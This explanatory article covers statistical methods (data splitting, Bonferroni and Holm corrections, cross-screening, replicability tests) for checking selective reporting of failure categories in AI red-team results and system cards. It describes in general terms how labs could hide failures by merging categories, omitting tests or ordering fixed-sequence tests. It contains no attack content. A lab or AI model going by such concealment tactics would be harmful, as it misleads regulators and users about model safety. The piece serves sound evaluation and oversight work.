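# Explore-confirm-replicate data splitting as a check on selective reporting in AI red-team reports

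## How chance and choice select the failure categories in a red-team report

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what makes it behave badly. The attackers may be staff, outside experts or other AI models. They write prompts, hold long conversations or plant instructions in a document that the system will read, then record whether the system behaves as they intended. AI companies red-team their models before release and publish part of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

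Companies sort red-team results into failure categories, which are named kinds of bad behaviour such as fraud assistance or privacy leaks. Someone has to decide which categories to test, which to report and which to call a problem. A category can look bad by chance. The company's choices also matter, because it usually both runs the tests and writes the report. Biostatisticians face the same problem in studies that measure many outcomes. One family of their designs, explore-confirm-replicate data splitting, divides a dataset so that researchers can search one part freely, test what they found on data they have not seen, and check whether separate parts agree, while capping the probability of a false claim. How useful such a design could be for red-team reports depends on how companies come to include or omit categories.

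### From attempts to failure rates

The unit of counting is the attempt, one independent try at eliciting a failure. An adaptive campaign, in which the attacker adjusts each message to the last reply, is one attempt however many messages it takes. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each conditioned on the one before, has run one trial. Counting the probes separately would multiply the apparent sample size by a hundred.

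A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI had a separate model grade whether Grok assisted with or refused several thousand requests that violated its policy. Kaur notes that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate of successful attempts against the same model.

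The observed share of successes, often called the attack success rate, estimates the category's failure rate, which is the probability that an attempt in that category succeeds. The estimate differs from the true rate by chance. With 100 attempts and a true failure rate of 5%, a tester will count five successes on average, but the count will fall between one and nine 97% of the time.

### What chance does with twelve categories

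Suppose a lab tests 12 categories with 100 attempts each. It has set a tolerated rate of 5% and counts a category as failing if its failure rate is higher. For each category, the analyst starts with a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many successful attempts as the lab observed if the rate were exactly 5%. Eight successes give a p-value of 0.13, nine give 0.063 and ten give 0.028. At the conventional 0.05 level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less, which here requires at least ten successes. The analyst can then make a failure claim, which is a statement, backed by a test, that the category's failure rate exceeds the tolerated rate.

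The 0.05 is an error rate for a single test. Now let all 12 categories sit exactly at the tolerated rate, so that nothing is wrong anywhere. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly producing no claim. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them produces a claim anyway is

1 − 0.95¹² = 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

When a model has nothing to find, the lab still has a 46% chance of at least one "finding" and a 12% chance of two or more. The 46% is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of making at least one false claim among all the claims tested together. With 30 categories, the FWER would be 79%.

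These figures shift somewhat in practice because successes come in whole numbers. With 100 attempts, the ten-success rule has an actual error rate of 2.8% per category, and the FWER is 29%; larger samples bring it closer to 46%. The tests may also depend on one another, for instance because one over-strict judge scores all 12 categories and raises their success counts together. Even then, the FWER cannot exceed the sum of the separate error rates, which is 60% at 0.05 each. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, uses that bound and tests each category at 0.05 divided by 12, about 0.0042. In the example, this raises the threshold from ten successes to 13, so the tests also miss more real failures.

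A significance filter also inflates the failure rates that pass through it. If a category's true failure rate is 8% and the lab reports the category only when at least ten of 100 attempts succeed, every rate the lab can publish for it is at least 10%.

| True failure rate | Chance that the category reaches significance | Average observed rate when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the tolerated rate) | 2.8% | 10.6% |
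| 8% | 28% | 11.4% |
| 15% | 94% | 15.4% |

A reader who sees a published rate of about 11% can hardly tell whether the category's true rate is at the tolerated level or well above it. The exaggeration is worst when the test has little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real failure, and it nearly disappears at a true rate of 15%. Fresh data remove the exaggeration, because if the lab ran 100 new attempts on the category with a true rate of 8% and published the result whatever it was, the published rate would average 8%.

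Choosing which results to report by their scores can also be a deliberate precaution. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that it tested several snapshots from different points in training, and that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. If five snapshots each had a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the highest score would still average about 56%. Anthropic prefers to overestimate when assessing how dangerous a model might be, but 56% would be a poor estimate of the released model's performance.

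### Reporting noise and leaving out failures

Cherry-picking can mean reporting noise as a finding, as when a category at 5% happens to yield ten successes and the lab announces a failure. It can also mean leaving out real failures. The FWER measures only false claims, so a report that claims no failures has an FWER of zero, however badly the model behaves.

A lab can omit real failures without intending to mislead. Suppose three of the 12 categories are real failures, each with a failure rate of 8%, and the lab publishes every significant result and nothing else. Each of the three has a 72% chance of falling short of the ten successes needed for significance, so there is a 38% chance that the report mentions none of them.

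A lab that wants to omit a failure can decline to test the category, test it and not report the result, or redraw the categories. Suppose one category gives 12 successes in 100 attempts, for a p-value of 0.004, and a neighbouring one gives three in 100. If the lab merges them, the count is 15 in 200, the p-value is 0.078, and the failure is no longer significant.

Labs redraw categories for ordinary reasons too. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged child grooming and sexualization into one evaluation. Each change may well be sensible, but a merged or split category no longer has a counterpart in the previous card, which makes the two cards harder to compare.

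Academic researchers are tempted mostly to report noise, because discoveries get published and advance careers. A lab reporting on its own model is tempted instead to leave failures out, because reporting one can delay a release, put off customers or draw in a regulator, while omitting it does the lab no harm unless an outsider finds it. Kaur says that no reform of method resolves this conflict of interest, and therefore recommends independent evaluation.

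A lab may still want to report a chance result if it looks like an improvement. If a new model is no better than its predecessor in any of 12 categories, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 independent tests at the 0.05 level will falsely show an improvement the lab could announce.

### What current system cards disclose

Recent cards report many unfavorable results, some of them by category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests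 less often than any other model compared.

Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had included a similar admission about single harmful requests. In the card for the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, which the company says it largely dealt with by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai. These admissions show that Anthropic does not suppress every failure, but they don't indicate how many failures the same documents leave out.

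Anthropic qualifies some of the declines it reports. It describes the election-integrity results of Opus 5.5 as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error", and places a small drop in the factual accuracy of Mythos 5.1 "within error bars". Both phrases are more informative than a bare percentage, since they imply that someone worked out the uncertainty. But a difference within the margin of error is one that the test failed to detect, and small tests miss many real differences.

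In Kaur's simulation, an analyst using a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection of harmful requests, has a 22.6% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance, the analyst would need about 3,679 prompts per model. A model whose failure rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1% would likewise count as unchanged in roughly three out of four comparisons of this size.

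xAI's card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, is coarser. The company gives rates to two decimal places for whole evaluations, with no breakdown by failure category, no exact counts and no intervals. On its main set of harmful requests the rate is 0.00. If that set held 3,000 requests, 14 violations would still round to the same figure, and all 14 could belong to one category.

The card also includes unflattering results, however. On AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks for AI agents, xAI reports a violation rate of 0.30. In an audit with operator instructions that encouraged misuse, the rate was 0.32, up from 0.16 for Grok 4 and 0.20 for Grok 4.1. The company also calls the new model "significantly more honest" than Grok 4 without naming a test. The measured dishonesty rate fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size if there were 30 questions, but almost never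 if there were 300.

OpenAI's percentages also need a count of the requests behind them. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to talk the model into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 91.5% came from 200 requests, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 95%; with 2,000 requests, it would run from about 90% to 93%. The gain over the older model is real in either case, but a reader checking whether the failure rate is below a tolerated limit of, say, 10% would reach a different answer with each sample size.

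Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed separate cards, addenda and updates for GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and several other systems. Anyone who wants to control the family-wise error rate (FWER) across such results must first decide whether the family of tests covers one card or the whole series, because that choice affects how strict each test must be.

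All of this presumes a threshold. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model falls short of the company's second biological-risk threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. The complaint concerns ratings of dangerous ability, which depend more on expert judgement than counts of refusals do, but it also applies to failure rates. If a lab has not fixed a tolerated rate in advance, it has no null hypothesis to test, and it can decide whether a figure is bad after seeing it.

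Older disclosures did worse on the most basic item, the counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one reported result in them gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and no document gave the information needed to judge how far individual outcomes depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and works for APIsec, a security company that may gain from demand for stricter testing. The affiliation matters less than it would for a matter of opinion, because readers can easily check the finding against the nine documents. The review does not cover the 2026 cards.

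An exact count of failures can still leave the important rate unknown. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur computes a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from those numbers. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases the attack worked on only about half of the responses. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it can't be calculated from a count of prompts.

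### Subjects that developers leave out

Missing subjects are easier to document than missing results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 developर्स' release-time reports and 183 later sources, 152 of them produced entirely by outsiders. It scored their coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the labour behind data and content moderation. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and its coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

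Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from, who moderated it and what the training cost. Reuel and colleagues learned in interviews that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless product adoption or regulatory compliance depends on them. That fits the view that labs report information when doing so benefits them. The evidence is indirect, because several of the seven subjects are not behaviours a red team could elicit, and giving something low priority is different from hiding it.

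Readers also cannot tell from the coverage scores whether a developer never ran an evaluation or ran it and withheld the result. Red-team reports have the same limitation. A lab that tested 15 categories and reported only the 12 with acceptable results would produce the same document as a lab that tested 12 and found all of them acceptable, unless the first lab had preregistered its categories by publishing the list before testing.

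## Splitting one dataset to explore and then confirm

A lab can explore its red-team results freely and still test what it finds, without collecting new data, if it sets part of its data aside first. Before anyone looks at the results, an analyst randomly divides the attempts into a planning sample and held-out data. The lab's staff may explore the planning sample however they like. They can read transcripts, try several tests, merge categories or drop categories that look harmless. They then write a testing plan that lists the hypotheses, the tests, their order and each test's error level. The analyst runs the plan once on the held-out data, which nobody who wrote the plan has seen, and reports the result.

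The lab has 100 attempts in each of 12 categories and tolerates a 5% success rate. It puts 40 attempts per category into the planning sample and holds out 60. Fraud assistance and privacy leaks look worst in the planning sample, so the testing plan includes only those two. With two tests instead of 12, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold for each test at 0.025 instead of 0.0042. A category then needs at least eight successes in its 60 held-out attempts to support a failure claim (p = 0.0098), because seven give a p-value of 0.030, which is above the threshold.

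### Why exploring does not spoil the later test

Suppose all 12 categories are exactly at the tolerated rate. If an analyst picks the worst-looking category and tests it at the 0.05 level on the same attempts, the risk of a false claim is 46%, the same as if they had tested all 12, because the worst-looking category is significant whenever any of them is. Testing that category on held-out attempts instead reduces the risk to at most 5%. Those attempts are independent of the ones that made the category look bad, so its success count has the same distribution as if the analyst had chosen the category at random.

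Bekerman, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Planning for Gold*, give the general proof in two lines. Hold the planning sample fixed at whatever it turned out to be. The testing plan is then fixed too: it names certain hypotheses and gives each an error level, and the levels add up to α, the total the analyst is willing to risk. Each true null hypothesis on the list has at most its own level as its chance of rejection, so

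P(at least one false claim, given the planning sample) ≤ sum of the levels = α.

This holds for every possible planning sample, so it also holds on average over all of them. The proof does not depend on how the analyst chose the hypotheses. Even merging two categories after seeing their counts cannot raise the false-claim rate if the analyst does it in the planning sample. Merging can still hide a failure, because a category that the plan leaves out is not tested.

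The proof requires the plan to depend only on the planning sample. If a colleague mentions one held-out count while the team is still choosing categories, the planning sample alone no longer determines the plan, and the bound fails.

The method also requires the two parts to be independent, which a random split of the rows in a spreadsheet does not guarantee. For clustered data, Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, say that each cluster should be assigned whole to one side or the other. Suppose a category has 20 attack templates with ten near-identical attempts from each, and each template either works every time or never does. If the analyst puts five attempts from every template on each side, the held-out results will match those in the planning sample, and the confirming test will repeat whatever the exploration found.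 Zhao and colleagues rule out the method for a single time series in which every observation depends on the ones before it, which has no separate clusters to divide.

### What Cox found in 1975

In 1975, the statistician David Cox worked out how much is lost by splitting a dataset. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) describes his idealised problem and results. In one version, nine of ten groups of measurements have a true mean of zero and one has a positive mean. The analyst uses a share of each group's measurements to pick the group with the highest average, then tests only that group on its remaining measurements, with no correction. The competing method tests the highest average in the full data and corrects for having chosen it from ten groups.

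Cox counted a success only when the analyst both picked the right group and got a significant result. The table gives the chance of success when the effect is four times the standard error of a group's full average and the test uses the 0.1 level. The last column is Cox's own result, and the two before it follow from his formula.

| Share used for planning | Picks the right group | Confirms it, if picked | Both |
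|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 99% | 60% |
| 40% | 82% | 97% | 79% |
| 60% | 92% | 89% | 82% |

Using the full data without splitting succeeds 95% of the time. When the data is split, nearly all the failures with a small planning sample come from choosing the wrong group, while a large planning sample starts to leave too little data for the confirming test. For an effect half as large, the best split in the table succeeds 26% of the time, compared with 37% for the full data. Cox judged splitting quite efficient for a method that gives the analyst so much freedom.

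He also objected that, because the split is random, two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers. Vovk split simulated datasets 100 times each and found that, when the effect was moderate, whether the result was significant depended strongly on the split. Vovk proposes replacing p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The average of many e-values is also an e-value, so an analyst can average over many splits until almost no randomness remains. A lab that stays with p-values can at least fix the random seed before any results exist, so that no one can redraw the split until it gives the answer they want.

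### Hidden bias and the parameter Gamma

Most of the later work on splitting concerns observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. To learn how eating fish affects the blood, for example, researchers may pair each person who eats a lot of it with someone of the same age, sex and income who eats little. If the pairing accounted for every relevant trait, either member of a pair would have been equally likely to be the fish eater. But some trait that nobody measured may have made one member more likely than the other to eat a lot of fish.

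The parameter Γ (gamma) caps that tilt. It is the largest factor by which the odds of being the fish eater may differ between the two members of a pair. Each member's chance of being the fish eater can range from 1/(1 + Γ) to Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1 the coin is fair, at Γ = 2 the chance can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and at Γ = 11 it can be from 1/12 to 11/12.

Researchers do not know the true bias, so they carry out a sensitivity analysis. They compute the largest p-value that any bias up to a given Γ could produce, and see how far they can raise Γ before the result stops being significant. Suppose the fish eater has the higher mercury level in 80 of 100 pairs. If a fair coin decided who in each pair ate fish, the p-value is below one in a billion. If fish has no effect but Γ is 2, the fish eater could still have the higher level with probability 2/3, and the p-value could be as high as 0.0024.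 At Γ = 3 it could be 0.15, so the result stays significant under a hidden bias of 2 but might not under a bias of 3.

A red-team test of one failure rate against a fixed limit does not involve Γ, because it does not compare two groups. Γ still matters for judging the evidence on splitting, because splitting shows its largest gains in studies that allow for a Γ well above 1.

### How much data to hold out

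Heller, Rosenbaum and Small (2009), in *Split Samples and Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies*, argued for using a small planning sample. Some outcomes are far more robust to hidden bias than others, and researchers can rarely tell which without looking at data. Heller and colleagues split 1,000 matched pairs into 100 for planning and 900 for analysis. They found that this often materially improved the design sensitivity, which is the level of hidden bias (Γ) a study could withstand with unlimited pairs. They also found splitting much more effective in observational studies than in randomized experiments.

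A tenth was enough in a much larger study of newborns in Philadelphia, where five hospitals had abruptly closed their obstetrics units. In *Using Split Samples and Evidence Factors in an Observational Study*, Zhang, Small and colleagues (2011) used a planning sample of about 13,000 of the 132,786 pairs of mothers to frame hypotheses, then tested those on the rest. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tenth of a study with 234 pairs would be only 23 pairs, perhaps too few to choose sensibly among dozens of outcomes.

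The fraction in these studies was a matter of judgement. Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, calculate it instead, using plasmode datasets, which are real data with artificial effects planted in them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the measured outcomes of the untreated group, and add an invented treatment effect to a random selection of the outcomes.
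2. Split the resulting dataset at some fraction, forward the outcomes that pass a Bonferroni-corrected test in the planning sample, and test those on the rest with a new correction for the number forwarded.
3. Record what share of the planted effects the analysis found, and average this over many such datasets.
4. Repeat for every fraction from 1% to 99% and choose the one that found the most.

To control the FWER, Yin and Small recommend holding out about 60% of the data for analysis, which leaves about 40% for planning. One passage of their paper describes the 60% as the planning share, but their algorithm and their own application define it as the share held out for analysis. Heller and colleagues used only a tenth of their data for planning. Yin and Small's planning share is probably larger partly because of the second step, since few outcomes can pass a strict test in a small planning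 sample. When they instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims made, they hold out about 90%.

The exact share of data held out matters little. With ten outcomes, 200 pairs and no allowance for hidden bias, any held-out share from 40% to 80% came within 5% of the best power. The best split detected 39% of the planted effects, compared with 34% for a Bonferroni correction on the unsplit data. With 500 pairs, the Bonferroni correction did better, detecting 92% compared with 86% for the best split.

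Comparisons across levels of bias in the same simulations are less reliable. With ten outcomes and 1,000 pairs, power rises from 0.01 at Γ = 1.75 to 1 at Γ = 2, although allowing for more bias should make effects harder to find. The most likely explanation is that each setting drew its own effect sizes, and only one of the ten outcomes had an effect.

A lab could apply the same idea to red-team data by planting a few failures of known size in an earlier model's results and seeing which split recovers them most often.

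The analyst must also decide how many hypotheses to forward. Forwarding too many brings back the multiple-testing correction that the split was meant to avoid, but real effects go untested if too few are forwarded. Bekerman and colleagues use the planning sample to estimate how much hidden bias each outcome can withstand, and how uncertain that estimate is. They then forward the outcomes that have a reasonable chance of significance in the held-out data. A cruder rule, forwarding every outcome that is significant in the planning sample, can still beat a correction on the full data. In their simulation with 1,000 people, 500 outcomes, ten real effects and an allowance for hidden bias of Γ = 3.5, this rule had a power of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the full-data correction. They add that it often does worse than full-data methods with fewer outcomes or a smaller allowance for bias, and a typical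 red-team report has both.

### Rules for the confirming tests

If the testing plan contains more than one hypothesis, it must specify how it will keep the FWER at α. The same problem arises in drug trials that measure several outcomes, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes the usual procedures.

The **Bonferroni** correction tests each of m hypotheses at α/m. A plan can also split α unequally, as long as it fixes the shares in advance. With α = 0.05, for example, it can give 0.04 to one hypothesis and 0.01 to another.

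In Holm's procedure, the analyst orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, up to α for the largest. The analyst stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before it. The FWER stays at or below α even though the thresholds loosen. Suppose m₀ of the hypotheses are true nulls. When the analyst first rejects one of them, all m₀ are still on the list, so the threshold at that step is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of their m₀ p-values falls that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects and sometimes more, and both control the FWER however the tests depend on one another.

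In a **fixed-sequence** procedure, the analyst tests the hypotheses in a preset order, each at the full α, and stops at the first non-significant result. α does not have to be divided among the tests, because a false claim can occur only if the analyst rejects the first true null on the list, which has a probability of at most α. The risk is that a poorly chosen order can keep a strong result from counting. In an example from the FDA, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001, so the second finding does not count as significant.

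The example lab had two categories to confirm, fraud assistance first and privacy leaks second. Suppose privacy leaks succeed in nine of the 60 held-out attempts (p = 0.003). The claims the lab can make depend on the procedure and on whether fraud assistance succeeds seven times (p = 0.030) or six (p = 0.079).

| Procedure | Claims with seven fraud successes | Claims with six |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Privacy only | Privacy only |
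| Holm | Both | Privacy only |
| Fixed sequence, fraud first | Both | None |

A lab that does not want to report failures could exploit the last procedure by putting a category it knows to be harmless first, because that test would almost certainly end the sequence. A fallback procedure reduces this problem by reserving some of α for later tests. With two hypotheses, it might test the first at 0.025 and the second at 0.05 if the first succeeds, or at 0.025 if it does not. Privacy leaks would pass at either level.

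In **gatekeeping**, a lab sorts its hypotheses into families and tests a later family only if the results from an earlier one meet a set condition. It might first test whether the model assists with fraud and whether it leaks private data, and then test whether these failures also occur in other languages. Under serial gatekeeping, every hypothesis in the first family must pass. The lab can test each one at the full 0.05 level because it makes no claim unless all of them pass, and it can then use the full 0.05 for the second family as well. Six fraud successes would not be enough to pass, so the lab would not test the second family.

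Under parallel gatekeeping, the lab needs only one success in the first family to test the next, but it has to divide α within the first family. If it gives 0.025 each to fraud assistance and privacy leaks, and only privacy leaks pass, it can carry that category's 0.025 forward to the questions about languages but loses the 0.025 it gave to fraud assistance.

### Random cross-screening

After a single split, the planning sample no longer counts as evidence. In the example, the lab has paid for 40 attempts per category and used them only to choose. Zhao and colleagues devised random cross-screening so that every observation could serve for both planning and testing. It has four steps:

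1. Split the data in half at random.
2. Use the first half in any way at all to choose hypotheses, and a test for each. Test them on the second half with a procedure that keeps the FWER there at or below α/2.
3. Do the same in reverse, using the second half to plan the tests on the first.
4. Reject a hypothesis if either half rejected it.

If the lab with 12 categories forwards two from each half, it runs four tests at 0.0125 each.

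The proof that this controls the FWER applies the argument for a single split twice. Let E₂ be the event that the tests on the second half produce at least one false claim. Hold the first half fixed at whatever data it contains. The plan for the second half is then fixed too, and step 2 guarantees that P(E₂, given the first half) ≤ α/2. Since this is true for every possible first half, averaging gives P(E₂) ≤ α/2. The same argument in reverse gives P(E₁) ≤ α/2 for false claims on the first half. Cross-screening makes a false claim only if at least one of the two events occurs, so

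P(E₁ or E₂) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) ≤ α/2 + α/2 = α.

Zhao and colleagues explain that E₁ and E₂ are not independent even though the halves are. Each event depends on both halves, one for the plan and the other for the test. The two probabilities of 0.025 are therefore added, which bounds the combined chance at 0.05. If the events were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.975² = 0.0494, which is slightly lower.

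Suppose an analyst tests one true null hypothesis, that an average is zero, using a contrived but permitted plan. The analyst tests the first half of the data for an average with the same sign as the second half's, and tests the second half for an average with the opposite sign to the first half's. Each test has a false-claim rate of 0.025. The tests can never both reject, because the two averages would need to have the same sign and opposite signs at once. The chance that either test rejects is therefore exactly 0.05, and any smaller figure would be wrong.

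The proof's conditions are harder to meet in practice than in theory, because someone who explores the first half and then opens the second to plan the reverse analysis has already seen the first-half data which that analysis will test. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the choice to an explicit algorithm, such as "forward the two categories with the smallest p-values". They note that the guarantee also holds if one colleague explores the first half and another explores the second without communicating. The two-team version of the design builds on this arrangement.

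They also advise forwarding far fewer hypotheses than the full list from each half, but at least one, since testing nothing can only lose power. They consider it better still to forward an ordered list and test it in a fixed sequence, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff. With few hypotheses and no hidden bias to allow for, cross-screening generally does worse than a plain multiple-testing correction on the full data.

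### The fish study

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from the 2013–2014 US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They paired 234 adults who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish or shellfish in the previous month with 234 who had eaten one or none, matching on gender, age, income, race, education and smoking. They then compared the pairs on 46 biomarkers, mostly from blood tests.

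For the conventional analysis they used the Bonferroni correction. A biomarker might be higher or lower in fish eaters, so 46 biomarkers require 92 one-sided tests, and each biomarker's corrected p-value is 92 times its smallest one. For cross-screening they split the pairs into two halves of 117 and selected from each half the two biomarkers whose results withstood the most hidden bias, to test on the other half. They selected total blood mercury and methyl mercury both times. They also used the selection half to choose the direction of each test, so cross-screening needed only four one-sided tests and multiplied the p-values by four.

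| Hidden bias allowed | Blood mercury, Bonferroni | Blood mercury, cross-screening | Methyl mercury, Bonferroni | Methyl mercury, cross-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Γ = 9 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Γ = 11 | 0.505 | 0.035 | 0.405 | 0.031 |

At Γ = 11, the uncorrected p-value for blood mercury in the second half was 0.00865, and multiplying by 4 to correct it gives 0.035. The full data has twice as many pairs and, as expected, gave a smaller uncorrected p-value, about 0.0055, but correcting it means multiplying by 92, which gives 0.505.

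Part of the advantage came from a better test. The Bonferroni analysis used only Wilcoxon's signed rank test, while cross-screening chose between that and a newer statistic that gives less weight to pairs with small differences. At Γ = 9, cross-screening with Wilcoxon's test in the second half would have given 4 × 0.00647 = 0.026 for blood mercury. The smaller number of tests therefore accounts for the drop from 0.095 to 0.026, and the change of statistic accounts for the further drop to 0.015.

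The conclusions of the two analyses also differ less than the gap between 0.505 and 0.035 might suggest. Under the Bonferroni correction, the blood mercury finding still holds at Γ = 8, with a p-value of 0.030. With cross-screening, it holds at Γ = 11. In both analyses, an unmeasured trait would have to change the odds greatly to explain the result, which is unsurprising for mercury and fish.

Cross-screening also missed a difference in inorganic mercury that the Bonferroni analysis found. The difference remained significant at Γ = 1.25 and lost significance only at about Γ = 1.76. Cross-screening did not select that biomarker in either half for testing in the other, so it could not confirm the difference.

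At Γ = 11, the null hypothesis for blood mercury was rejected only in the second half of the data. The first half's p-value was 0.046, or 0.18 after multiplying by four. Cross-screening needs a rejection in only one half, but a replicability claim would have required rejections in both.

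## Adding replication with two independent teams

In the fish study at Γ = 11, one half of the data was enough for a claim about blood mercury, because cross-screening tests the global null hypothesis that the effect is absent from both parts of the data. A rejection in either part supports the claim that the effect is present in at least one of them. A replicability claim, that the effect is present in both parts, requires a rejection in each.

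When an effect exists in only one part, rejecting the global null is correct but a replicability claim is an error. Such effects can be common. *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (Bogomolov and Heller, 2015) compared two studies that each measured gene activity with 22,283 probes. It estimated that 61% of the probes had a signal in at least one study, but only 29% had one in both. *Replicability Across Multiple Studies* (Bogomolov and Heller, 2023) gives the example of Crohn's disease. Geneticists have linked it to more than 70 regions of the genome in people of European ancestry, but have confirmed only a few of those regions in East Asian populations.

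Pooling the parts can hide a difference between them. If a red team finds a failure rate of 20% in one part and 0% in another of equal size, the pooled rate of 10% doesn't describe either part.

Under the definition in the 2023 review, an effect replicates if it has the same direction in both parts, even if its size differs greatly. Some statisticians object that a large effect followed by a tiny one should not count. One remedy is to set a minimum effect size in advance, and in a red-team analysis the tolerated rate already serves as that minimum. If the tolerated rate is 5%, a replicability claim is true only when both failure rates exceed 5%, so it would be true for rates of 8% and 40% but false for 40% and 4%.

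### What a replication can rule out

The value of a replication depends on how the researchers divided the data. Bogomolov and Heller argue that a random split cannot establish replicability, because both halves contain the same biases. If a judge wrongly counts borderline refusals as successful attacks, for example, both halves will show the same inflated failure rates. Zhao and colleagues also point out that after a random split each hypothesis still refers to the whole population, so it cannot be true for one half and false for the other.

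Splitting the data along a meaningful factor can make replication more informative. *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study* (Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with studies of whether eating fish prolongs life. If fish eaters in New York live longer, repeating the study in Philadelphia adds little, because fish is fairly expensive in both cities and may appeal to people who look after their health. A study of fishermen's wives in Norway is more useful, because they may eat fish that their husbands could not sell. These wives may also differ from other women, perhaps by living in the countryside and getting more exercise, but a sceptic would then need two separate biases to explain away both results.

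### The Bogomolov–Heller procedure

In their 2015 paper, Bogomolov and Heller set out a procedure that caps the chance of any false replicability claim at α:

1. Select promising hypotheses from each part, using only that part's data. Let S₁ be the number selected from the first part and S₂ the number selected from the second.
2. In each part, test only the hypotheses selected from the other part, with a procedure that keeps the FWER at or below α/2.
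3. Make a replicability claim for every hypothesis that the tests reject in both parts.

If the analyst uses the Bonferroni correction in step 2, a hypothesis with p-values p₁ and p₂ in the two parts must satisfy

p₁ ≤ α/(2S₂) and p₂ ≤ α/(2S₁).

The same rule can be written as a single number, the r-value, which is the smallest FWER at which the analyst could make the claim:

r = max(2S₂p₁, 2S₁p₂).

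Suppose the lab with 12 categories puts 50 attempts from each category into each part. Fraud assistance succeeds seven times in the first part (p₁ = 0.0118) and eight times in the second (p₂ = 0.0032). The lab selects three categories from the first part and two from the second, including fraud assistance both times. The r-value for fraud assistance is the larger of 2 × 2 × 0.0118 = 0.047 and 2 × 3 × 0.0032 = 0.019. Since 0.047 is below 0.05, the lab can claim that fraud assistance exceeds the tolerated rate in both parts.

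A simpler method would apply a Bonferroni correction for all 12 categories in each part and claim only the categories that pass in both. That also keeps the FWER at or below α, but both p-values would have to be below 0.05/12 = 0.0042, and fraud assistance would fail. The selective procedure has looser thresholds whenever the analyst selects fewer than half of the hypotheses from each part.

Treating every effect found in both parts of the data as replicated is not safe in general. Suppose half of the many effects tested are strong but exist only in the first part, and the other half are strong but exist only in the second. If the analyst controls only the false discovery rate in each part, each list of findings will include a few chance results alongside the many real ones. Any effect on both lists will then be a false replicability claim, because it is real in only one part.

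### Why the procedure controls false claims

The proof's one condition is that whenever a null hypothesis is true in one part, its p-value there is independent of all the p-values from the other part. Two independent sets of attempts satisfy this condition. Within a part, the p-values may depend on one another in any way. The condition therefore holds even if one attack template works in several categories, provided that all attempts from that template are in the same part.

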